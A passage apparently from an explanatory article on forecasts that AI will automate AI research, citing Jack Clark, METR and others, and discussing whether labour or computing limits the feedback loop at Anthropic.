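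Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to estimate that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032. That estimate predates most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. By contrast, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

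If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the pace at Anthropic should keep rising beyond twice the old rate, even if its supply of chips grows no faster than before. AI should also start making important contributions to training methods without a researcher's help. METR reports some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role, but most research progress at Anthropic still comes from people using AI as an assistant. If computing is the bottleneck, the pace should level off while untested ideas accumulate and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on chips for experiments. Anthropic's surplus of ideas fits this prediction, although a shortage of staff time could also explain it.

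Companies could test the disagreement directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They note that using AI for the labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But on the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and managers are unlikely to guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With ten times the AI labour, research effort would be 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if it is 2, a gap that an experiment should be able to detect.
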